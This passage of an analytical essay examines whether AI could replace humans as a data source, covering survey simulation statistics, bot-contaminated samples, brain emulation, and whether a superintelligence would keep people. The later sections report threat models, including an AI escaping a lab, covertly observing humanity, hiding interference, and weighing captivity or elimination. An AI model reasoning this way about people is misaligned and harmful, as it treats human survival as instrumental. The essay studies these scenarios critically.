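In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model on the panel than without it. Higher agreement is welcome if disagreement is mostly error, but if people really do differ, adding the model obscures those differences. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it makes a panel too unanimous. They also recommend testing groups of annotators separately. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when the panels came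 from all the annotators, but three of them failed when the panels came only from Latinx annotators.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the annotators. Omar and colleagues could compare labels with the correct answers for one set of photographs. Eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the people labelling those photographs were right 94 per cent of the time. If most of them had mistaken a deer for a horse, a model that made the same mistake could have passed. Preferences have no separate correct answer that the majority could get wrong, although a panel can still misrepresent the wider public.

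### The range of preferences

People can only state a preference among the responses they are shown. Developers usually have one or more language models write those responses, which may all reflect similar values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much this narrows the choice. They recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and showed each person 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations. For each request, participants chose among responses, some of which were written to reflect opposing values. The main analysis used two scales from research on global values, one running from traditional and religious to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

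In every country, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. When the models answered in English, their scores were almost all secular and self-expressive, and the range of those scores included only 41 per cent of the people's scores.

Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help. On average, when a model wrote four separate responses to a request, only 15 per cent of these sets included a traditional response and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. A grieving person who wants a response that draws on her faith can't express that preference if all four responses are secular. Standard training methods couldn't learn such preferences from existing datasets for the same reason.

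When the researchers told a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the proportions rose to 60 and 53 per cent. One model with this instruction provided more useful variety than 21 models without it. The researchers used the method to collect over 233,000 comparisons from people in the five countries and published them as the Community Alignment dataset.

The 41 per cent figure therefore describes what the models do by default, not the limits of what they can write. It also depends on another model's classification of their responses, which was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on examples with known labels. Still, the study shows that models can supply variation without supplying ground truth. They could produce more varied options when told to, but finding out how many people wanted each kind took 15,000 people.

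### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

A pollster can question a small sample of real people, simulate the same people, and use the differences between the real and simulated answers to correct a much larger simulation. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method.

Suppose n people give real answers Y, and the simulation gives an answer f for each of them. The pollster also has N simulated answers for other members of the population. Her estimate is

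estimate = average of the N simulated answers + average of (Y − f) over the n people.

If 55 per cent of the simulated residents favour a bypass, and the simulation overstates support by five points among the people she questioned, she subtracts five and estimates 50 per cent. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulations, calls this five-point difference the rectifier and stresses that the corrected estimate is valid even if the simulation is biased.

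The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be very large and the first term can almost vanish. Suppose the variance of the real answers is 0.25, the variance of the simulation's errors is 0.15, and the pollster questions 500 people. The variance of her estimate is 0.15/500 = 0.0003. With real answers alone, she would need

0.25/0.0003 ≈ 833 people

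to do as well. The simulation has saved her 333 interviews, but it hasn't removed the need for the other 500.

For yes-or-no questions, an error variance of 0.15 means that roughly 15 per cent of the simulated answers are wrong about the individual. If a quarter are wrong, with errors equally common in both directions, the error variance is 0.25 and the simulation does not improve the estimate. If more than a quarter are wrong, the formula above gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulation would.

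The pollster can avoid making things worse by multiplying every simulated answer by a suitable weight. With the best weight and unlimited simulations, n people are worth

n/(1 − r²)

people, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they represented, which would make 500 people worth about 521. A simulation that gave everyone the same answer would add nothing at all, even if that answer happened to equal the true average, because the pollster couldn't know this without asking people.

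Measured gains have been modest so far. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated answers on two panel surveys covering nutrition, politics and economics. Simulated answers alone were biased by 24 to 86 per cent, and correcting them with human answers reduced the bias to below 5 per cent. But the effective sample size grew by at most 14 per cent, so a survey of 500 people would be at most as precise as one of 570. The paper also found that a pollster with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for fine-tuning the model.

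The method does not require an accurate simulation, but the people questioned must be a random sample of the population, or the pollster must know how likely each person was to take part so that she can reweight their answers. The larger simulation must represent the same population. The model must not have been trained on the answers used to correct it, because its errors on those would be unusually small. A sample of a few dozen may be too small for the usual margin of error to be reliable.

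Deciding how many real people to ask each question is difficult too. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a firm that wants to know whether people would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and whether they would ban gas stoves. A model might simulate people's answers well on one question and badly on the other, and the firm must divide its budget between them before it has any human answers to compare with the model's. Even knowing the size of the errors wouldn't be enough. If a model always rated a drink two points too high, a few people's answers would be enough to correct it, but errors that vary from person to person take many more.

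*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a similar approach to training assistants, combining a small set of human preferences with a larger set of AI preferences. If such methods work well, developers will need fewer human comparisons, but they will still need some for each new kind of question.

### When people change

A correction may become inaccurate within months if opinion changes. In the example with 500 people, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √0.0003, or about 1.7 percentage points. If support for the bypass falls by half a percentage point a month, it will have fallen by that much after about three and a half months.

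A larger survey doesn't stay accurate for longer. With 50,000 people, the standard error would be 0.17 points, and the same decline would exceed it in about ten days. The pollster would have measured opinion in January very precisely but would need to survey people again to learn what they think in June.

A simulation might be able to follow the change. If the model is given local news that the bypass will cost twice as much as planned, its simulated residents may turn against the bypass just as the real ones do. The old correction then still works even though opinion has changed, because it depends on the simulation's errors staying the same. The pollster has to question more people to check that the errors haven't changed, although she may not need many.

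Wang and colleagues recommend continuously validating this kind of simulation, but note that checking predictions about a policy's long-term effects is expensive and hard to organise. Schwartz and Waters compare current AI testing to a clinical trial, and say developers also need something like the monitoring that continues after a medicine goes on sale. They point out that people and AI systems keep influencing each other. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may ask shorter questions and check its answers less often, so releasing a product can change the people its developer simulated.

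### When the human sample isn't human

Human samples can contain answers written by AI. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that could complete online surveys and get past the checks researchers use to catch bots. Real participants can also paste questions into a chatbot and submit its replies.

Suppose half of a town favours the bypass, the simulation puts support at 55 per cent, and a fifth of the survey's participants are bots that answer just as the simulation does. The survey will find 51 per cent support on average. The simulation's error will appear to be four points instead of five, so the corrected estimate will also be 51 per cent. The bots' answers will also make the simulation look more accurate about individuals than it is and make the margin of error too small.

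This contaminated sample is still much better than no sample. An unlimited simulation with a five-point bias is about as accurate as a survey of 100 real people, while one with a one-point bias is about as accurate as a survey of 2,500. Deliberate interference could do more harm. If a tenth of the participants were bots that always favoured the bypass, they would raise its apparent support from 50 to 55 per cent, and surveying more people from the same source wouldn't remove that error.

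People can also give unreliable answers when AI doesn't influence them. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the alternative, and many people defend the swapped choice without noticing. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators who compare AI responses also fail to detect swapped preferences. Reward models trained on these unstable labels are affected, but standard measures of their quality show no visible change. The paper recommends checking annotators' choices for consistency and having them state their criteria before choosing. It warns against simply replacing annotators with language models, because the models it tested as judges relied on superficial cues.

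Those who argue that humans are irreplaceable therefore can't assume that human data is clean. They can still claim that people determine the truth about people, because a bot's answer to a survey doesn't change what any resident wants. But finding out what residents want becomes more expensive if researchers have to confirm that a person gave each answer, perhaps by interviewing people face to face or using records of behaviour such as ballots.

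## Would emulated human brains close the gap?

Digital twins and simulated customers imitate what people say and do, but nothing inside them resembles a brain. Someone who thinks simulations can replace people can concede all the failures of these substitutes and propose a better kind, such as a million brain emulations with bodies, families and jobs in a detailed simulated world.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains what emulation would add with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there wasn't one, because it reproduces the processes inside the brain as well as their results. Similarly, an emulation of Kugele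 and colleagues' pocket watch would include the spring, so it would stop if nobody wound it.

### Building an emulation

Technicians would first preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The images would have to show every connection between neurons. Ideally they would also show the molecules at each connection, which affect how strongly one neuron drives another, but electron microscopes capture very little molecular detail.

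Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring map, or connectome. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two separate ones, so people have to check its work. An uncorrected error would send signals to the wrong place.

A wiring map doesn't show how the neurons behave. Modellers have to give each neuron equations and numbers that set, for example, how much input makes it fire and how its connections change with use. In small animals, they can choose numbers that reproduce recordings of the living brain. But very different sets of numbers can reproduce the same recording, and some will give wrong results in a new situation. The rules for learning are especially important because an emulation whose connections never changed might remember its childhood but form no lasting memory of this morning, so it couldn't show how people change their minds.

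The emulation also needs a body and surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how closely the body must match the original. Motor skills are tuned to a particular pair of arms, and hormones affect mood, but people who lose limbs or organs keep their memories and personalities. Like Lee's rocket simulator, the simulated surroundings contain only what somebody put into them.

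Finally, the builders have to test the emulation. Realistic behaviour is weak evidence on its own. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) demonstrated this by connecting a worm's wiring map to the simulated body of a fruit fly. An artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the result isn't evidence of how flies walk. A better test would also compare the emulation's neural activity with recordings that the builders hadn't used to build it, and check that silencing a neuron has the same effect in the emulation as in the real brain.

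### From worms to people

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for small animals. In September 2026, a team published the first map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. The other figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

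| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, still being checked | Eye control, responses to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Complete | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the visual cortex |
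| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | No particular person's behaviour |

Biologists published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986, but the map alone hasn't been enough for anyone to emulate a worm. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced models, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces one kind of movement. When another team activated some of the worm's neurons and recorded how others responded, the signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

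Claims about emulating fly brains have gone beyond what the science supports. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder pointed out in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon hadn't released the new part, the link to the body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work, is a senior scientist at Eon and one of Zanichelli's co-authors.

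After the male fly's map appeared, hobbyists posted videos of simulated flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind them and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

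Light scatters in brain tissue, so no current or easily foreseeable method can record every neuron in a living mouse, let alone a person. Modellers would therefore have to infer how human neurons behave from their shapes and molecules, using rules learned in smaller animals. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this inference an unsolved problem.

The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Max Schons, who led the project, expects a human emulation in the next few decades, though he says in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, that he once found the idea absurd. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for checking the map. Schons now thinks that it could take five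 years and cost $100 million, thanks to new ways of enlarging and labelling tissue and to AI that traces neurons. These advances don't show how to turn a map into a working emulation.

### The cost of a million emulations

For simplified models of a mouse's neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, one human brain requires

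86 billion × (0.3 to 4 million) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. A million brains running at normal speed would need 2.6 × 10²² to 3.4 × 10²³ operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 zettabytes.

Memory is the tighter limit. An Nvidia Blackwell Ultra processor holds 288 gigabytes, so a single emulation would fill 4,500 to 9,000 of them, and the whole population would fill 4.5 to 9 billion, or about 1.3 to 2.6 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that all the world's digital storage came to about 16 zettabytes in 2025.

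An emulation could need far more or far less computing power than estimated, because nobody knows how much detail it requires. Modelling more of each neuron's chemistry would take more computing power. Simulating every atom looks unrealistic even for one neuron, since such simulations rarely cover more than a few millionths of a second. A superintelligence might find shortcuts that reduce the computation without changing the emulation's behaviour.

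Recent zebrafish brain-mapping projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and even at $1 per neuron it would cost $86 billion. A simulated population of a million would therefore probably consist of many copies of a few people.

Suppose the builders scan 100 people and make 10,000 copies of each. If all the copies of each person answer a question alike, the million answers are only as informative as 100 interviews. The copies could lead different lives and come to disagree, which would add variety, but they would still have only 100 distinct childhoods. To supply new childhoods, the builders would also have to simulate how a child's brain grows.

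### Calibrating them against the living

Even an excellent emulation of a person would soon diverge from the life that person would have led, because small differences grow and events in the simulated world would be different. This needn't matter for an AI that only has to learn how people typically behave. An assistant could practise with emulated customers who get confused, lose patience or change their minds for human reasons. If the emulations were faithful, they would probably supply all the variation the assistant needed.

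Facts about living people are harder to replace. Emulated residents might reject a bypass that the real town wants, so a pollster would still have to correct their answers with a human sample. But if emulations' answers had a correlation of 0.9 with those of the people they represented, 500 human interviews would be as informative as about 2,600 without emulations. With Peng and colleagues' digital twins, the same 500 would be as informative as about 521.

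But current scanning methods destroy the brain, so researchers couldn't measure that correlation in the usual way. Peng and colleagues could invite people back and ask them the same new questions as their twins. The builders of an emulation could compare it only with recordings and interviews made before the person died. To check its answers to new questions, they would need other living people.

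How long modellers would still need living people depends on the kind of error. If the modellers left out a stress hormone, every emulation would be too calm. They could discover this by comparing emulations with living people, and because human biology changes slowly, the correction should last for generations. But if the simulated world lacks a rumour that is spreading through the real one, the emulations will react to the wrong circumstances. Correcting that kind of error requires fresh information from the real world every time.

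This helps to settle an exchange under *AI Needs Us?*. A commenter thought an AI could do without people once it had calibrated its simulations, but the essay's author doubted the calibration could succeed. The commenter added that even a working simulation would need to be checked against the original. An AI could probably stop checking the biology after a while, but it would have to keep checking current events. But the commenter had in mind an AI that uses simulations to predict other AIs it might meet in space, and the civilisations that built them, and that AI wouldn't need to keep up with what living people think.

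The commenter also suggested that an AI could avoid simulated brains altogether by keeping real people on thousands of real planets and faking only the sky, as in *The Truman Show*. That would remove the need to calibrate the people, but the AI would still need a great many real people.

### Would emulations be people?

*AI Needs Us?* quotes a moral objection to such simulations from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. In the novel, some predictions are possible only if the simulator models individuals in enough detail for each to have a personality. The narrator asks how these individuals could react so convincingly without also hoping and suffering. If they do hope and suffer, switching off the simulation kills them. Banks called this the Simming Problem.

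The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for wrongs that an AI commits against minds inside its own computations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people to study human psychology, then destroys them when it has nothing more to learn from them. A population of emulations kept for research would fit this description closely.

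The objection is serious even if emulations are unlikely to be people. If the chance is 1 per cent, deleting a million of them kills 10,000 people in expectation. A developer could instead store the emulations, at 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes each, and perhaps restart them later. That would avoid killing them, but it wouldn't undo anything they had suffered while running.

One reply is that an AI might predict behaviour without creating a mind. A language model can write a convincing letter from a grieving widow, and few people think this involves any actual grief. Tuthill and colleagues' walking fly also shows that realistic behaviour can come from the wrong mechanism. This reply is probably enough for many purposes. For example, an AI can forecast tomorrow's umbrella sales without emulating anyone.

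The reply is weakest where emulations would be most useful. People turn to emulation because imitations are poor at predicting individuals and responses to unfamiliar situations. If reproducing the mechanism is the only way to fix this, the AI has to include whatever makes a person respond to a threat or a loss, and that may be what makes the person suffer. Nobody knows how to leave out the suffering and keep the predictions, though it might be possible.

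Another reply is that consciousness may depend on what a mind is made of. Supporters of integrated information theory, including the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, hold that it depends on how the physical parts of the hardware affect one another. On their view, an ordinary computer could perfectly emulate a brain and have almost no consciousness.

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a surgeon who replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She goes on talking as before, and he finds it implausible that her consciousness could fade without her noticing. Tononi and Koch could answer that chips wired together like neurons are physically very different from an ordinary computer running a program. No experiment has settled whether an emulation would be conscious. Its testimony wouldn't help much, because a faithful copy of a conscious person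 would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

Mineault is confident that today's virtual flies aren't conscious. A complete human emulation would be much harder to judge. If Tononi and Koch are right, an AI could have accurate emulations of people that feel nothing, and would need living people only for facts about their own lives.

If emulations are conscious, they have their own opinions and wishes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, mentions that emulations might one day provide a "ground-truth" for human values. The wishes of conscious emulations would be direct evidence of what some people want, though biological people might want something else. Building a city of a million such emulations would show that people can exist without biological brains, but an AI learning from the city would still be learning from a million people.

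## If real people remain the better source, would an advanced AI keep them?

An AI could learn things from people that it can't learn any other way and still have no reason to keep them alive. Medical researchers can still learn from the smallpox virus, for example, but vaccination wiped out the disease, and governments now keep the virus only as research samples in two high-security laboratories. So the last step in the argument for irreplaceable humans, from "people are informative" to "an advanced AI would preserve them", needs separate support.

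### From trade to information

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) survey proposals for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of task. They discuss an older argument for keeping people, based on comparative advantage. Even if an AI did everything better than people, both could gain if people did the work where they were least far behind and the AI did the rest.

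Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that these gains might not be enough for people to live on, and that an AI could get rid of people and trade with better partners instead. They borrow an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had pushed the value of a horse's work below the cost of its feed.

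People seem to be in a stronger position than horses were, because perhaps nothing can replace a person as a source of facts about people. While preparing the survey, one of its authors asked readers of an internet forum for arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity. They offered few. One recalled an interview in which the novelist Vernor Vinge described humanity as a backup system, since people would build machines again if all the existing ones failed. Another expected superintelligences to study human history closely for clues about aliens they might meet, even if they only wanted gold atoms.

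Others doubted that an AI's interest in history would protect anyone. One thought that a single generation of living people would provide more than enough data. The reader who had raised the subject answered that humanity might remain a useful clue for billions of years. Somebody else pointed out that even if the subject were inexhaustible, studying it would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of.

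### What the information would have to be worth

That objection can be written as an inequality. Suppose an AI is deciding how to use some land, energy and materials. Let V(a) be what it expects to gain from option a, judged by its own goals, and C(a) what the option costs. It will keep a large, free population for the sake of information only if

V(free people) − C(free people) ≥ V(a) − C(a)

for every alternative a. The alternatives include an archive, a small captive population, brain emulations and something unrelated to people. So the AI has to value the information, value it more than it costs, and have no better way of getting it. Showing that people are uniquely informative doesn't establish any of this, because the AI may not care about what they reveal.

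*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a speculative forum essay, argues that almost any superintelligence would preserve humanity as a source of new patterns, because a better model of the world helps with nearly every goal. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips might one day meet a rival that only wanted to make screwdrivers, and some pattern in human civilisation might help it win. In the essay's view, simulated experience could not supply new patterns because it only unpacks what the AI already knows.

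An AI with this motive values a fact only if it might change what the AI does, as a locked door might change a delivery robot's route. Most facts about people are useful because people can buy things, follow instructions or resist. An AI that runs a bus company needs to know which routes people want, but only while it has passengers. The possible war with a screwdriver maker avoids this problem, but it relies on a remote chance that human behaviour will turn out to be relevant.

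The essay also ranks learning below survival and assumes that people pose no threat. But people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become the kind of rival that the paperclip maker fears.

An AI might instead value learning for its own sake, as Elon Musk hopes. The forum objection about π applies here too, because computing its digits would also be an endless way to learn. *AI Needs Us?* answers that a superintelligence must value increasingly complex subjects, and would therefore prefer humanity to π. But this depends on how complexity is measured. Kolmogorov's measure, for example, gives high scores to random coin tosses. An AI that sought patterns it could learn, rather than complexity alone, would have better reason to study people, although it might find richer patterns elsewhere.

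How much an AI would give up by keeping people depends on what other resources it has. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the planet alone and lose very little. This is probably the most favourable case for the defenders, since even slightly useful information might then be worth having. But the AI would first have to get through a period in which Earth's resources were all it had. One reader in the forum discussion also observed that storing detailed scans and blueprints of people would take few resources. They would take up far less room than a living civilisation.

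### How much does one more person add?

Suppose an AI is estimating what share of people prefer tea to coffee. If it asks 10,000 people chosen at random, its standard error is at most 0.5 percentage points. With a million people, the error is at most 0.05 points, but few decisions would depend on the difference. An AI that needed to know only common preferences could learn nearly all of them from a tiny part of humanity.

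Rare traits require many more people. If one person in a million has a mutation that protects against some disease, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains nobody with it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 99 per cent.

If a genetic variant occurs in one person in a million, the AI would need about three million people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one carrier. Among eight billion people there would be about 8,000 carriers. This is a good reason to examine a large population, but not necessarily to keep it, because the AI could sequence everyone once and store the results.

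The harder case is a trait that nobody has thought to look for. The AI can't count the kinds of thing it hasn't seen, but it can estimate the chance that its next observation will be one of them. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ N₁/n,

where n is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why, set one observation aside and look at the others. Its kind is missing from them only if it appeared once. So N₁ of the n observations would have been new if they had come last.

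Suppose the AI asks 10,000 people what they call the end slice of a loaf of bread and gets 80 different words, 40 of them from only one person each. The chance that the next person uses a new word is about 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent. If the number of words grows with the square root of the number of people, a million people will give about 800 words, 400 of them from only one person each, and the chance of a new one will fall to 0.04 per cent.

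On this assumption the AI will never run out of new words, but each will take longer to find. If a new word is worth 1,000 times the resources needed to ask one person, asking one more person is worth four times the resources it uses after 10,000 people, but only 0.4 times after a million. The AI should stop somewhere in between, even though it knows there are more words to find. This supports the suspicion of the forum reader who asked about resources that an endless supply of novelty isn't enough to keep a rational learner interested.

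The estimate also depends on what counts as a new kind. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order no pack has been in before, but nobody learns much from that order. Every human life is also unprecedented if described in enough detail, so a defender has to show that people keep producing novelty the AI can use.

Defenders have a better argument, which is that people change. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that all the observations come from the same unchanging source, but people keep inventing new words and other things. An AI could learn a great deal about human nature from one generation's data without learning what the next generation will invent. To keep up, it could question a fresh sample every year, but it couldn't keep only the sample and dispose of everybody else. Ten thousand people left on their own would soon develop their own slang, institutions and worries,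 and would stop being a sample of the larger society. An AI that wanted to know what a civilisation of billions would do next would therefore have to keep the whole population.

This answer gives the AI a reason to preserve humanity only if it already has a lasting interest in a civilisation of that size. An AI that wanted human inventions in general might get enough of them from a much smaller population, or might find its own inventions more useful.

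### Farms and designed minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, they accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives, but say it could get them by designing a wide range of AI minds. These minds could be far more diverse than people and use less energy. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that a person and a chess program playing together now do worse than the program alone.

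The chess example shows that human advice can become useless, but an AI might still want to study people. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right in principle about variation. Strouse and colleagues needed only artificial partners to train their cooking agent, and a superintelligence could presumably create far more varied minds than those partners. But today's language models tend to give similar answers unless somebody tells them to differ, so the claim is more about what a superintelligence could do than about what engineers have achieved.

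*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* allows that an AI might need humans, and gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it cared about a peculiar kind of symmetry that only humans have, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person or engineer improved humans, and it would house them using as few resources as possible.

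Farmers have bred hens that lay faster and birds with breasts so heavy that some can't walk, and they keep many of them in miserable conditions because it makes eggs cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about chickens, not from anyone's desire for eggs. They think the same reasoning applies to an AI that values truth, because free, healthy people wouldn't be the most efficient producers of whatever truths it wanted.

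The comparison works less well for variety than for symmetry or eggs. An AI that wanted human variety wouldn't clone one person a billion times, because the clones would add little. But it could still bring together parents who would never have met, edit their children's genes and raise each child in a different invented culture. The resulting population might be more varied than today's, but the people in it would suffer terribly.

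The comparison also fails if the AI wants ground truth about free people. Although a caged hen lays much the same egg as a free one, a caged person makes different choices, so watching her reveals little about what free people do.

### Would interference spoil the data?

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that a superintelligence's main reason to leave people alone is that the less it interferes with civilisation, the purer the patterns it can observe. In the paper's scenario, an AI escapes from a laboratory, secures its own survival, quietly expands into space, and leaves part of itself behind to watch humanity, which might never learn of the escape.

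One reader asked whether the AI would do better with a human race "pressed into servitude", a more compliant engineered species, or a carefully designed chaotic machine. The author replied that interference would contaminate the data, much as text written by one language model contaminates the training of the next.

The analogy with language models is only partly right. A model that trains on its own output learns nothing further about people, whereas a captive is a person outside the model and can still behave in ways it doesn't predict. But data from captives describe life in captivity, which is a serious flaw if the AI is trying to learn how free people live. Captives might still supply plenty of new ideas or unusual behaviour.

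Interference can also reveal things that watching can't, as when the robot slid the mug uphill. An AI studying societies would have similar reasons to experiment. One participant in the forum discussion listed the ability to experiment as an advantage of raising people for study, since history offers only one scenario. A careful experimenter would leave some people alone for comparison, but that wouldn't protect the rest. The AI could also hide its interference, for example by keeping people on planets with a fake sky, so that they behaved as if they were free.

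As evidence, the essay notes that people have founded an environmental movement, shielded isolated islanders from contact and sterilised Mars probes as they have become more powerful. The Mars probes are the best example, because engineers sterilise them partly so that later missions won't mistake microbes from Earth for Martian life. But sterilising a probe takes little effort, and nobody could sterilise a crew of settlers. People protect the islanders and the environment largely because they care about them, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say an AI might lack that motive. People have also cleared many forests, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note.

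Even if the AI adopted non-interference, people might not have good lives. An AI that wanted unspoiled data would watch a plague without helping. The essay calls humanity "the Potosí mine of pure complexity", after a silver mountain in what is now Bolivia. Spanish colonists mined Potosí with forced labour, and its output fell once they had taken the richest ore.

An AI might also stop needing fresh data. The commenter on *AI Needs Us?* who expected calibrated simulations to replace people added that the AI would turn off the simulations too once it had learned enough. The AI would still need living people to keep up with current events, but if it stopped caring about those events, it could stop observing people and eliminate them.

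### Simulation Theology

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Josef Habdank (2026) proposes another reason for an AI to keep people free. His Simulation Theology is a worldview for AI systems based on the hypothesis that our universe is a computer simulation. In this worldview, an optimiser outside the simulation is training a collective human mind for work in the optimiser's own reality, much as engineers train thousands of copies of a virtual robot before putting the result into a real body. Each human life is one training run. An AI that harmed humanity would ruin the training, and the optimiser might then shut down the simulation with the AI inside it.

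In this story, the AI doesn't have to learn anything from people. It needs them because the optimiser does. The people are also already simulated, and good enough to train minds for the world outside. So even if the story were true, it would be an example of simulated people replacing real ones, and wouldn't support the claim that they can't.

Habdank takes the mechanism from psychology. He cites research in which people with psychopathic traits behaved better if they believed in an all-seeing god who punishes wrongdoing, but he warns that the pattern has exceptions and may not apply to machines. A participant in the earlier forum discussion similarly asked whether programmers could make an AI believe that a smarter overseer was watching it in a sandbox and would punish it for destroying humanity.

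The belief doesn't have to be certain to work. Let p be the probability the AI gives to the optimiser's existence, q the chance that the optimiser would respond to some harm by ending the simulation, L what the AI would lose and G what it would gain from the harm. The AI has reason to hold back if

pqL > G.

If p is one in a thousand and q is one in ten, the loss has to be more than 10,000 times the gain. An AI that expected to last for millions of years might well judge the loss to be that large. But it would also have to consider other possible optimisers. One might be training the AI rather than humanity, and the AI would have some evidence for this, because engineers do train AI systems in simulated environments. If that optimiser rewarded ruthlessness, it could cancel the first one's effect on the calculation. In the first version of the paper, Habdank concedes that a superintelligence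 might reject the worldview if it found a simpler alternative.

### Does the optimiser need free people?

Habdank's Simulation Theology argues that a human farm wouldn't serve the optimiser, which needs free and varied lives because its training is on-policy. On-policy training uses only experience produced by the learner's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. If an AI took over people's choices, the experience would no longer come from the human policy, so the optimiser couldn't use it.

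Engineers often train walking robots on-policy, but they also use off-policy methods, which learn from actions that some other policy chose. One method reweights the data. Let f(a) be the probability that the policy in training chooses action a, b(a) the probability that the policy that produced the data chose it, and R(a) the resulting reward. Then

average of R under f = average of (f(a)/b(a)) × R(a) under b,

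as long as b sometimes takes every action that f might take.

Records from walkers who chose sides of a corridor by tossing a coin can be weighted to represent a robot that keeps left 90 per cent of the time. Each record of keeping left gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each record of keeping right gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Because the weights are uneven, it takes about 1.64 of these records to provide as much information as one from the robot itself. For a sequence of choices, the weights multiply, so matching one record from the robot takes about 140 records for ten choices (1.64¹⁰) and more than 10²¹ for a hundred.

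Reweighting therefore gives Habdank's premise some support, because a human life contains far more than a hundred choices. Other off-policy methods avoid the multiplication. Q-learning, for instance, estimates how good each action is in each situation and can update those estimates one step at a time, whoever chose the action. Developers also train systems on demonstrations, as they did with Waymo's driving system and MolmoBot. On-policy training can be more stable, but engineers choose whether to use it, and nobody knows what an optimiser outside the universe would choose.

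On-policy training wouldn't rule out farms anyway. A robot practising in a locked room still produces on-policy data if it chooses its own movements, and a captive who makes her own choices would too. To exclude farms, Habdank must also assume that the optimiser needs experience from many different circumstances. He includes this assumption in his first version, where he argues that repetitive lives would give the optimiser almost nothing to learn from. Engineers vary the friction and lighting in a robot's simulator for the same reason. This assumption rules out keeping everyone in identical conditions, but an AI could still hold people captive in a wide range of unpleasant ones.

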